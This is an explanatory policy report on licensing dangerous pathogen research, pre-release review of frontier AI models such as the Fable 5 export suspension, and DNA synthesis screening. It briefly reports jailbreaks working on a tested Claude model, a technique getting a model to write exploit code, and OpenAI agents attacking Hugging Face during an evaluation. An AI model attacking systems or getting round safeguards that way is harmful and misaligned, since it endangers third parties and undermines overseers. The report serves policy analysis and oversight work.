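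But scientists now have to predict what an experiment will do, and two honest committees could disagree. The policy is also confusing because it allows "potential" dangerous research after review but states that a risk mitigation plan is not a way to permit it. Infectious disease experts also fear the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy exempts essential medical products and countermeasures, but a scientist may not know at the start whether an experiment will lead to one.

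The policy covers some privately funded work. Any institution that receives federal life-sciences money must look for dangerous research funded by others and report it every year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" these institutions to have plans for stopping that research. For institutions without federal money, the whole review process is only a recommendation, though ignoring it may affect their chances of future funding. The policy states that stopping this research nationwide would require a new statute.

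The policy is only partly in operation. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, but another gives them 180, until 16 January 2027. Institutions must set up their review committees by the January date. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the new review system is in place.

### Canada's broader licence

Canada licenses work with a much wider range of pathogens, whoever pays for it. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, generally requires a licence for human pathogens in risk group 2 or above, which includes common causes of disease such as *Salmonella*. Staff who work with the most security-sensitive agents also need clearance. A laboratory like the one in Reedley would have needed a licence for the HIV and malaria samples alone. The drawback is that officials must oversee many laboratories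 that do routine work.

A broad licence does not settle which experiments scientists should do. In 2018, virologists at the University of Alberta reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. A private company had funded the work, hoping to develop a better vaccine. In the United States, the July 2026 policy would probably require review of a similar project if scientists sought federal money for it, but a private company could fund it without that review.

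### Why this licence is workable

The Select Agent Program regulates physical material. An inspector can compare the vials in a freezer with the inventory and find out who opened the door. Theft is harder to detect, because a thief can take a drop too small for anyone to notice and grow a large quantity from it. Someone who builds an agent from synthetic DNA does not need to steal it or request a transfer, so the effectiveness of licensing depends partly on suppliers screening DNA orders.

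Most legitimate researchers who work with dangerous pathogens are also tied to a place, because they need containment rooms, trained staff and equipment that are difficult to move. As a result, the programme had only 230 organisations to supervise in 2024. A criminal can work in a rented warehouse without proper containment, but registered laboratories and suppliers can refuse to send him pathogens. An AI licence, by contrast, would have to cover models whose weights someone can copy to another country in hours.

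A laboratory can check the list before starting work to see whether it needs a licence, and a prosecutor can use the list to prove that it should have had one. The programme gave up some coverage for this certainty, while the July 2026 policy made the opposite choice. The government could combine the two approaches by keeping the licence for listed agents and requiring every laboratory, whatever its funding, to seek review before trying to make any pathogen more dangerous.

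Any such extension would need inspectors. The current inspectors know the laboratories, have legal authority to enter them and can recommend suspension without waiting for an accident. If Congress extended the licence to thousands of laboratories without adding staff to the programme, inspectors would rarely visit most of the new licence holders.

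## Reviewing AI models before release

A laboratory in the United States needs permission to hold plague bacteria, but no US law requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model. The EU has no routine approval step either, although it can withdraw a dangerous model. China requires approval for chatbots open to the public. In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not create a licence for AI, his administration's use of export law took Anthropic's newest model off the market for 18 days.

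### What a licensing law has to settle

The law has to specify when a developer must ask for permission. Officials can easily observe a public release, but employees may have been using the model for months by then. At the start of training there is no trained model to test, so officials could judge only the developer's security and plans. Developers also keep changing their models, so the law must also specify which changes need new permission.

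The application should contain evidence that officials can check, such as test results, a description of the safeguards and access to a version of the model without them. Officials also need a standard for approving or refusing it, which is the hardest part to write. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits and risks for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no stated use. A legislature could set an absolute limit, for example that a model must not help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Or it could set a relative limit, for example that a model must not add much to what people can already do with existing tools. The relative limit seems fairer to each applicant, but if one dangerous model passes review by mistake, or a foreign company publishes one, later models that are just as dangerous could then pass too. Officials would have to use their judgement under either limit, since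 a good test result is weak evidence that a model is safe.

A review deadline protects developers from endless delay, but the law must also specify what happens if the agency misses it. In the United States, a 1938 law generally let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless officials objected. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for approval. If an agency reviewing AI models were short of staff, the 1938 rule would let models through by default, and the 1962 rule would keep developers waiting.

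The workload could be considerable. If the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of large models each submitted four versions a year and each review took 30 days, about four reviews would be under way at any time (48 × 30 ÷ 365). With ten specialists on each review, the agency would need about 40 specialists, and more if several developers applied in the same month.

A developer that is refused permission to release a model needs a fast way to appeal, because the model may be obsolete by the end of an ordinary lawsuit. The judges would need access to classified tests and trade secrets. A legislature could let outsiders appeal too, against a permission they consider reckless. The agency also needs the power to suspend or withdraw a permission. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but officials cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

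### What the main proposals leave blank

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller scheme that combined safety standards and reporting duties with possible licences for the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a licensing law that September. Two years later they introduced a more detailed bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

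| | *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When permission is needed | Before release, and possibly before training | Before developing "sophisticated" general-purpose models | Before release, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Evidence | Risk assessments and outside scrutiny | Programmes for testing, managing risk and reporting incidents | Whatever the Energy Department requests, including weights |
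| Standard for decision | Left to later standards | Blank | Blank |
| Time limit | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Appeal | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Power to stop release | Refusing or revoking a licence | Implied by the licence | Fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that do not take part |

The 2025 bill would bar developers from releasing a model without joining the Energy Department's testing programme, but it would not require the model to pass the tests. The department would propose permanent rules to Congress within about a year. Until then, a developer that had cooperated could release a model even if its test results were alarming.

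The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a more detailed procedure in a model law it published in 2024. A new agency would issue permits for the riskiest systems and have emergency powers. Developers of clearly harmless software, such as fraud detection, could opt out of the process by filing a short form.

Legislators often leave details to an agency, and nobody could have written a good test into a statute in 2023. But until someone sets the standard and the deadline, developers cannot estimate what a licence would cost, and the public cannot tell what it would prevent.

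### Government institutes that test but cannot refuse

In 2023, Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The United States followed with the body now called CAISI, part of NIST. Both test models by agreement with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not make the testing transparent to the public or include other frontier developers.

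In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team reported that publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) worked in most cases. Anthropic was free to release the model and did. Other models of the time had similar weaknesses, and this one was far less capable than those of 2026. An institute with licensing powers would still have had to decide whether the finding justified refusing a licence.

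### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after months of argument within his administration. An early draft would have made review mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure:

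1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
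4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through growing a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The order also sets no pass mark and grants no power to refuse a release. A company cannot enforce any of it in court, and the agencies must pay for the work from existing funds.

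The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, that agencies may define covered models too narrowly and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details of many models in government systems would also create a target for hackers. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and wants NIST to publish some.

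The agencies had until 1 August to design the full framework. On 3 August an official told CBS News that it was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters particularly to Britain's institute, which can test American models only if their developers agree.

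The administration has since concentrated on other measures. The White House Accord relies on auditors that companies hire, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no deadline in the accord for government review before release. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. It is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has meanwhile published a five-part plan for legislation, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

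### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the directive, which required a licence for any foreign person's access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

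Anthropic says the letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same code. The company had an interest in that result, but other researchers could try to reproduce it.

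Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision resulted from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI reached that view after the suspension, or if other officials weighed the risk differently.

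BIS used an "is informed" letter, with which it can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two legal bases for the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

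It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

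The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask the model a large number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes finished software, even though people can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

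Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the law courts normally use to review agency decisions. The export regulations generally let a company appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, but here his superior had signed the letter.

Anthropic negotiated instead. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Reddie (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June after BIS evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

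### Why critics call it licensing

Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. At the July hearing, Kessler told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a company's models if it bypasses the executive order's procedure, according to S&P Global. A developer that skips the voluntary review therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. Conner and ARI both call this a de facto licensing system.

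The order does not rule this out. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, but the Commerce Department relied on export law instead.

Commentators questioned whether the framework was truly voluntary even before the agencies finished it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says the order falls short of mandatory approval but seeks a similar result. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggests that companies with government contracts may have to take part in practice. In late July, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an open question.

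Developers have less certainty that they may sell a model than a licence would normally give them. The government suspended Fable 5 after helping to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for their tests. It also wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

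### China's registration system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Research models and internal tools are exempt. Registration has four main steps:

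1. The provider tests its training data and model. Under the technical requirements of February 2024, at least 96 per cent of 4,000 manually checked samples of training data must be acceptable, as must 90 per cent of 1,000 answers. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones.
2. The provider sends the results and details of its safeguards to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).
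3. Officials test the service themselves and pass the application to the national office.
4. If the CAC accepts the service, it publishes the registration, and the provider must display the name and number of the registered model.

Companies that build on a registered model through its interface go through a lighter local procedure. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. By 1 November 2025 it had registered 611, plus 306 under the lighter procedure.

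The process can be opaque even though the percentages are published. One developer told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that it had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear and had taken months to pass.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Export letter to Anthropic | China's registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| When permission is needed | Never formally; review comes before release to trusted partners | Before any foreign national uses the model | Before a service opens to the public |
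| Evidence | Access to the model | None specified | Test results, data sources and safeguards |
| Standard for decision | A classified threshold for coverage, none for approval | None stated | Published pass rates and officials' own tests |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access | None | None that companies can rely on |
| Appeal | None created | To the head of BIS, with limited review in court | No special procedure |
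| Power to stop release | None | Yes, through export penalties | Yes, by refusing registration or ordering a service to stop |

China could set pass marks because its tests mostly concern content, especially political content. An official can judge whether an answer is acceptable by reading it, but cannot judge in the same way whether a model would help someone complete laboratory work. A registered model may therefore be dangerous in ways the tests do not cover. China's experience does show that a state can review hundreds of services without halting the industry. A less intrusive government would find such reviews harder to enforce, because China can also block unregistered foreign services at its border.

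### Objections to licensing

Many critics doubt that any government can enforce rules on models, because a model is a file that people can copy. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that controlling the development of models would require controlling general-purpose computing, and would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to use the best models. The Fable 5 case supports part of this objection. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension blocked access to a capability that anyone could still get from Kimi K2.7, over which American officials had no comparable power.

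A licence can still be useful even if it doesn't control every copy of a model. It applies to the few companies that can train the most advanced models, before the weights spread. The delay gives defenders time, which is why Anthropic first offered its Mythos models to organisations that could use them to strengthen their own security. This benefit lasts only until others catch up, and a licence adds little if thieves can steal the weights before officials finish their review. Licensing therefore makes most sense for capabilities that no available model has, and for developers that also meet strict security requirements.

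Approval also tends to favour established companies. A 30-day wait hurts Google less than a start-up that is running out of money, and a large company can more easily get a meeting with a minister or a cabinet secretary. Trusted-partner lists can also favour their members. When Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations, competitors not on the list had to keep waiting. A high compute threshold would exempt most small developers, and a firm deadline would help the rest more than it would help well-connected companies. Neither measure would stop officials from picking their favourite partners, so the selection criteria would have to be public.

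Governments may not have enough experts to make good decisions. The bureau that suspended Fable 5 does not assess models itself, and the EU's AI Office is short of staff even for less demanding work. An agency could borrow specialists from federally funded research centres. It could also accept the staff and computing power that Anthropic has offered, but it would then depend on an applicant to examine the applicant's own models. Licensing would need fewer experts if reviews covered only two or three grave dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than safety in general.

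A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a check before public launch would not have prevented the attack. A law could add a security check before large training runs and another before employees use a model widely. But those two stages could triple the number of yearly decisions in the earlier example, from 48 to 144, and officials would have no finished model to test before training.

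Officials could also use their discretion to punish opponents. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic sought formal limits to stop the military from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. A federal judge later blocked the designation. About three months after Hegseth's decision, the administration suspended Anthropic's newest model.

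This sequence does not prove that the suspension was political, since the administration also persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model and it lifted Anthropic's controls within three weeks. But without stated reasons or a public standard, outsiders cannot rule out a political motive. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Asked a similar question by a Republican, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

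A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal to an independent court. This would make favouritism harder to hide than it is now. Some tests would have to remain secret to stay useful. Judges with security clearance could examine those tests, but the public would have to trust the judges' conclusions.

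## Making DNA suppliers screen their orders

Licensing laboratories does little to stop someone from building a listed virus from synthetic DNA in an unregistered building, but the DNA supplier can refuse the order. The United States will rely mainly on federal grant money to make suppliers screen orders, and no federal statute yet requires all suppliers to do so.

### How a supplier handles an order

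Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,500 nucleotides for vaccine research. The supplier receives the sequence, the customer's name and a delivery address. Before making the gene, the supplier uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. The software may also compare the protein that the gene encodes, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

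The supplier also checks the customer. It can confirm that the laboratory exists, the person works there and the delivery address belongs to the university. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a guide from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the department's 2023 guidance extends this check to everyone who later receives a sequence of concern. This matters because the first buyer may be a reseller, or a colleague who orders for a whole university department.

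If the software flags the sequence or the customer looks doubtful, an employee investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, as Gammack describes. The flagged gene may be a harmless one that many bacteria share. Or it may come from a dangerous virus, but a university may be able to show that its biosafety committee has approved a vaccine project that needs it. Software cannot make the final decision because the same sequence can be acceptable in one order and alarming in another.

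The supplier then ships the gene or refuses the order. A refused customer can try another company that doesn't know about the refusal, so the US policy of November 2026 requires suppliers to report concerns they cannot resolve. Either way, the supplier keeps a record of the order. If an unusual pathogen appeared years later, investigators could compare its genome with old orders.

### Resemblance and function

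Most screening software checks whether ordered DNA resembles sequences from known pathogens or toxins. Under the US framework of 2024, suppliers were to examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order and flag those whose best match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The 1,500-nucleotide gene contains 1,301 overlapping stretches of that length. If a stretch resembled both a listed bacterium and a harmless one, the supplier needed to flag it only if the listed bacterium was the closer match.

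Two suppliers that use the same database should get the same answer, and an inspector can repeat the search. But the method depends on a list of organisms, which will omit some dangerous ones, and many genes in the listed organisms are harmless. The anthrax bacterium, for example, needs genes for ordinary tasks such as copying its DNA, and these pose no danger on their own. The framework let suppliers exempt sequences with no known link to disease or toxicity.

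Under functional screening, suppliers assess a sequence by what it does. A gene that makes a potent toxin would be a sequence of concern whichever organism it came from, while a housekeeping gene from anthrax would not. This reflects the danger better, but biologists do not know what many genes do, and a gene that is harmless in one microbe may be harmful in another. Two careful suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same order, and the stricter one would lose the sale. The US policy on gain-of-function research, which also replaced a list with a judgement about outcomes, has the same difficulty.

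A regulator can reduce the disagreement by making the judgement itself. Under the November policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, according to NTI. Suppliers would then apply NIST's decisions instead of their own, but a mistake by NIST would affect every supplier.

Both methods need regular updates. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade screening software in computer-based tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had shipped fixes before the study was published. The Hindustan Times article concludes that someone must pay for updates and check that suppliers install them.

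Suppliers need common test sets to tell whether one company's screening software is better than another's. NIST has produced a dataset for checking basic sequence screening, and Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares several tools on it. NIST would need to keep some of its test sequences secret and replace them often, as with AI tests.

### Orders split between suppliers

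A supplier normally sees only its own orders. If a customer divides a dangerous design among several companies, each may follow its screening rules correctly and still see only a part that looks harmless by itself. Someone has to look at the orders together, because better software at any one company would not solve this problem.

Suppliers could check each order through a shared service that compares it with recent orders placed with other suppliers. The obstacle is confidentiality, because a list of the genes a drug company has bought can reveal what it is developing. The service could store coded fingerprints instead of readable sequences and delete them after a fixed period. It would still raise false alarms, since ordinary laboratories also buy from several suppliers to save time or money.

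Suppliers could also share refusals, which would involve much less data. But other companies would then see mistaken refusals too, so an innocent scientist would need a quick way to correct the record. Competitors that agree not to serve a customer may also need protection from antitrust claims, as AI companies do when they agree to slow down.

The November policy partly addresses the problem by requiring verified screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, whose staff could notice the same customer at two suppliers. But the reports would not include a part that no service flags, and the suppliers' records would help investigators reconstruct the purchases only once they had a reason to look.

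### A million orders and ten thousand false alarms

Suppose suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that their screening software flags 95 per cent of the dangerous orders and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless orders | About 10,000 | About 989,990 | 999,990 |

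Even though the software catches 95 per cent of the dangerous orders, only about one flag in 1,050 would be correct. On average, employees would have to find nine or ten dangerous orders among about 10,000 flags. A supplier that treated every flagged customer as a suspect would almost always be wrong.

If each flag took a specialist an hour to review, at $80 an hour, the reviews would cost $800,000 a year, or 80 cents per order. Better software that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless orders would reduce this to about $80,000, and about one flag in 106 would be real. But a supplier can also reduce false alarms by setting its software to ignore weaker matches. If that lowered the detection rate to 80 per cent, the software would miss, on average, two dangerous orders a year instead of one every two years.

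The employees who review the flags make mistakes too. If they correctly cleared 99 per cent of the harmless flags and wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, they would refuse about 100 harmless orders and nine dangerous ones. One dangerous order would get through, either at the initial screening or at the review. If suppliers reported every refusal, the FBI would receive about 109 reports, of which one in 12 would concern a real threat. Investigators could handle that number much more easily than 10,000.

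The figure of 10 dangerous orders is invented, and nobody knows the true number. A reviewer might work for years without seeing a real case, and people who clear harmless flags all day can become careless. Under the November policy, NIST is to place mock orders, which give reviewers cases to find and test whether they catch them.

### From guidance to a funding condition

The US government spent 16 years moving from advice to a policy with penalties.

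| Date | Measure | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Health department guidance for suppliers of double-stranded DNA | Nobody |
| 2023 | Revised guidance, which added customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines | Nobody |
| April 2024 | White House framework | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, from April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order to revise or replace the framework within 90 days | Federal agencies |
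| November 2026 | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding, in stages until October 2027 |

The first guidance attracted little public attention. The US Department of Health and Human Services published a draft in November 2009 and received 22 responses in 60 days, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Epstein and colleagues report that suppliers adopted much of the guidance as an industry standard and updated that standard in 2017.

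The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) turned advice into a condition of funding. It gave agencies 180 days from its release on 29 April 2024 to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. That put the deadline in late October 2024, but Rutgers University, which had to apply the rule, gave its researchers a start date of 29 April 2025.

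Six days after that date, President Trump signed the executive order that also suspended some gain-of-function research. In it, he told officials to replace the framework with one that was more "verifiable" and took a "commonsense approach". The replacement was due in early August 2025, but officials took 15 months longer.

In the meantime, it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues say the order countermanded the funding requirement. ASPR told the public only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Lawyers and suppliers kept preparing for the framework's next stage, which was to introduce screening by function on 13 October 2026.

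That stage probably never operated in practice. Ram noted that suppliers still lacked guidance on 2 October, and the White House replaced the framework on 5 November, so the requirement could have applied for at most 23 days. No agency is publicly known to have enforced it. A supplier that spent money on new software for October may have to change it again to meet NIST's standards.

### What the November policy changes

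Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST checks them instead, and the mock attacks should reveal suppliers that have good screening software but ignore its warnings.

By the arithmetic used for audits, a supplier would have to catch all 59 of 59 mock orders to support a claim that it catches 95 per cent of such orders. Testing 200 suppliers this way would take 11,800 orders, each from a believable customer. NIST can test screening software far more cheaply, because many suppliers use the same few tools and nobody has to make or ship any DNA. It could test every tool thoroughly and make occasional surprise purchases from suppliers, although a few purchases would reveal only very poor screening.

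The policy penalizes buyers. NTI notes that one researcher's violation, such as buying from an uncertified supplier, can count against the whole institution. Universities will therefore have a strong reason to block uncertified suppliers in their purchasing systems instead of relying on each scientist to check. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, advises institutions to start assessing the policy's effects before the purchasing deadlines.

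The policy also links compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. Defendants can have to pay up to three times the government's loss. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so a laboratory manager who saw colleagues buying from a forbidden supplier could bring a case. Courts consider whether a false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay, and the policy's wording makes it harder for a university to argue that screening was a technicality. An honest mistake would not normally be enough, because the defendant must have known the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

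A supplier that screens badly risks losing its certification and its grant-funded customers, but one that sells only to private buyers faces no penalty under the policy. The policy states a hope for wider use but provides no way to achieve it. A later administration can also rewrite the policy without asking Congress, as happened to the 2024 framework.

The policy has been adopted but is not yet fully in force. According to 王, its requirements take effect over 340 days, so the last one starts in October 2027. Officials could not find out before then whether a university that makes a forbidden purchase will lose money or just get a warning from an agency.

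### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. It saves researchers days of waiting for delivery and keeps unpublished designs private. But no supplier sees the sequences unless the manufacturer builds a check into the machine.

The 2024 framework already covered sales of these machines. Under the November policy, a machine must also block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. Researchers can use a machine offline only in limited circumstances that meet NIST's conditions. An internet connection lets the manufacturer update the screening, but a laboratory that handles secret or commercially sensitive designs has good reasons to keep its equipment offline.

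Offline screening would protect confidentiality better, but the machine's copy of the software would gradually become outdated, and the owner would have physical control of it. An unconnected machine also can't alert anyone to a series of doubtful orders from the same customer, which a commercial supplier can notice.

The new rule applies only to machines that recipients of federal funding buy from now on. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science*, in an interview summarised by 王, that the many machines already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. A university might trade in an old machine for a discount on a newer model, but someone who bought one to avoid screening would have no reason to give it up.

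### What screening costs and why suppliers want a mandate

Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. They want competitors that skip screening to bear the same costs, which for companies like Gammack's include the sales lost when they occasionally turn a customer away. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible suppliers are at a disadvantage.

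The disadvantage grows as DNA becomes cheaper. Gronvall explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that software can handle most of the work, but a near-match still takes a highly paid employee's time. If an hour of review costs $80, it adds 8 per cent to the cost of a $1,000 gene and 80 per cent to that of a $100 one, so suppliers that compete on price have more reason to review less carefully as prices fall.

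A mandate would spread this cost across the industry. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Such estimates depend on how likely an attack is and how many attackers screening would stop, and nobody can measure either well. If the benefits are proportional to the likelihood of an attack, the analysis could have overestimated that likelihood 3.5-fold and screening would still pay for itself.

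Hovde and colleagues also answer the objection that mandatory screening would entrench the largest suppliers. They argue that a uniform standard would prevent regulatory capture. Free screening software supports their case because small companies don't have to develop their own. They still have to review flagged orders, though, and a firm with two employees cannot easily spare one for a day. A regulator could fund a shared team of reviewers for small suppliers, or pay for the first few hours of outside advice on a difficult order.

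A mandate could benefit established suppliers by driving out cheaper competitors and helping the suppliers defend themselves if a dangerous order got through. This self-interest doesn't make their argument wrong, since a legislator would want competitors that cut costs by not screening to start screening or leave the market. But it is a reason to publish the certification requirements and let new companies qualify quickly.

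In June 2026, supporters of a mandate published an open letter to legislators. Its signatories included executives of DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI's scholars helped organise the letter. AI companies have their own interest in the proposal, because if one of their models gave someone dangerous advice about a pathogen, a DNA supplier might still stop that person, and the supplier would bear most of the cost.

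### The bills in Congress

Senator Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would directly require suppliers to screen their orders, and the Commerce Department would write the rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill also provides for audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to place orders that a supplier should catch. Penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation.

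A penalty of that size could deter DNA suppliers from skipping screening, although similar sums would do little to deter a frontier AI developer. A supplier with 100,000 orders a year and the error rates in the earlier example would save about $80,000 a year by not reviewing its roughly 1,000 flags. A $750,000 penalty would outweigh that saving if the yearly chance of being caught exceeded about 11 per cent. The necessary chance is somewhat higher because the supplier would also save on software and keep some sales that it would otherwise refuse, but regular mock orders could plausibly catch suppliers often enough.

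Foreign suppliers would be harder to punish. Commerce could bar a supplier from the US market for failing an audit, but customs officers would struggle to find its products, since a useful quantity of DNA fits in an envelope. A rule for American buyers would help, because the government can inspect an American laboratory more easily than a factory abroad. The November policy already sets such a rule for federally funded laboratories.

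Beyond its rules for suppliers, S. 3741 would have NIST set up a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools and require the government to assess all its existing biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps, according to Mondaq. The assessment could address the private gain-of-function research that neither the select agent rules nor federal funding conditions cover.

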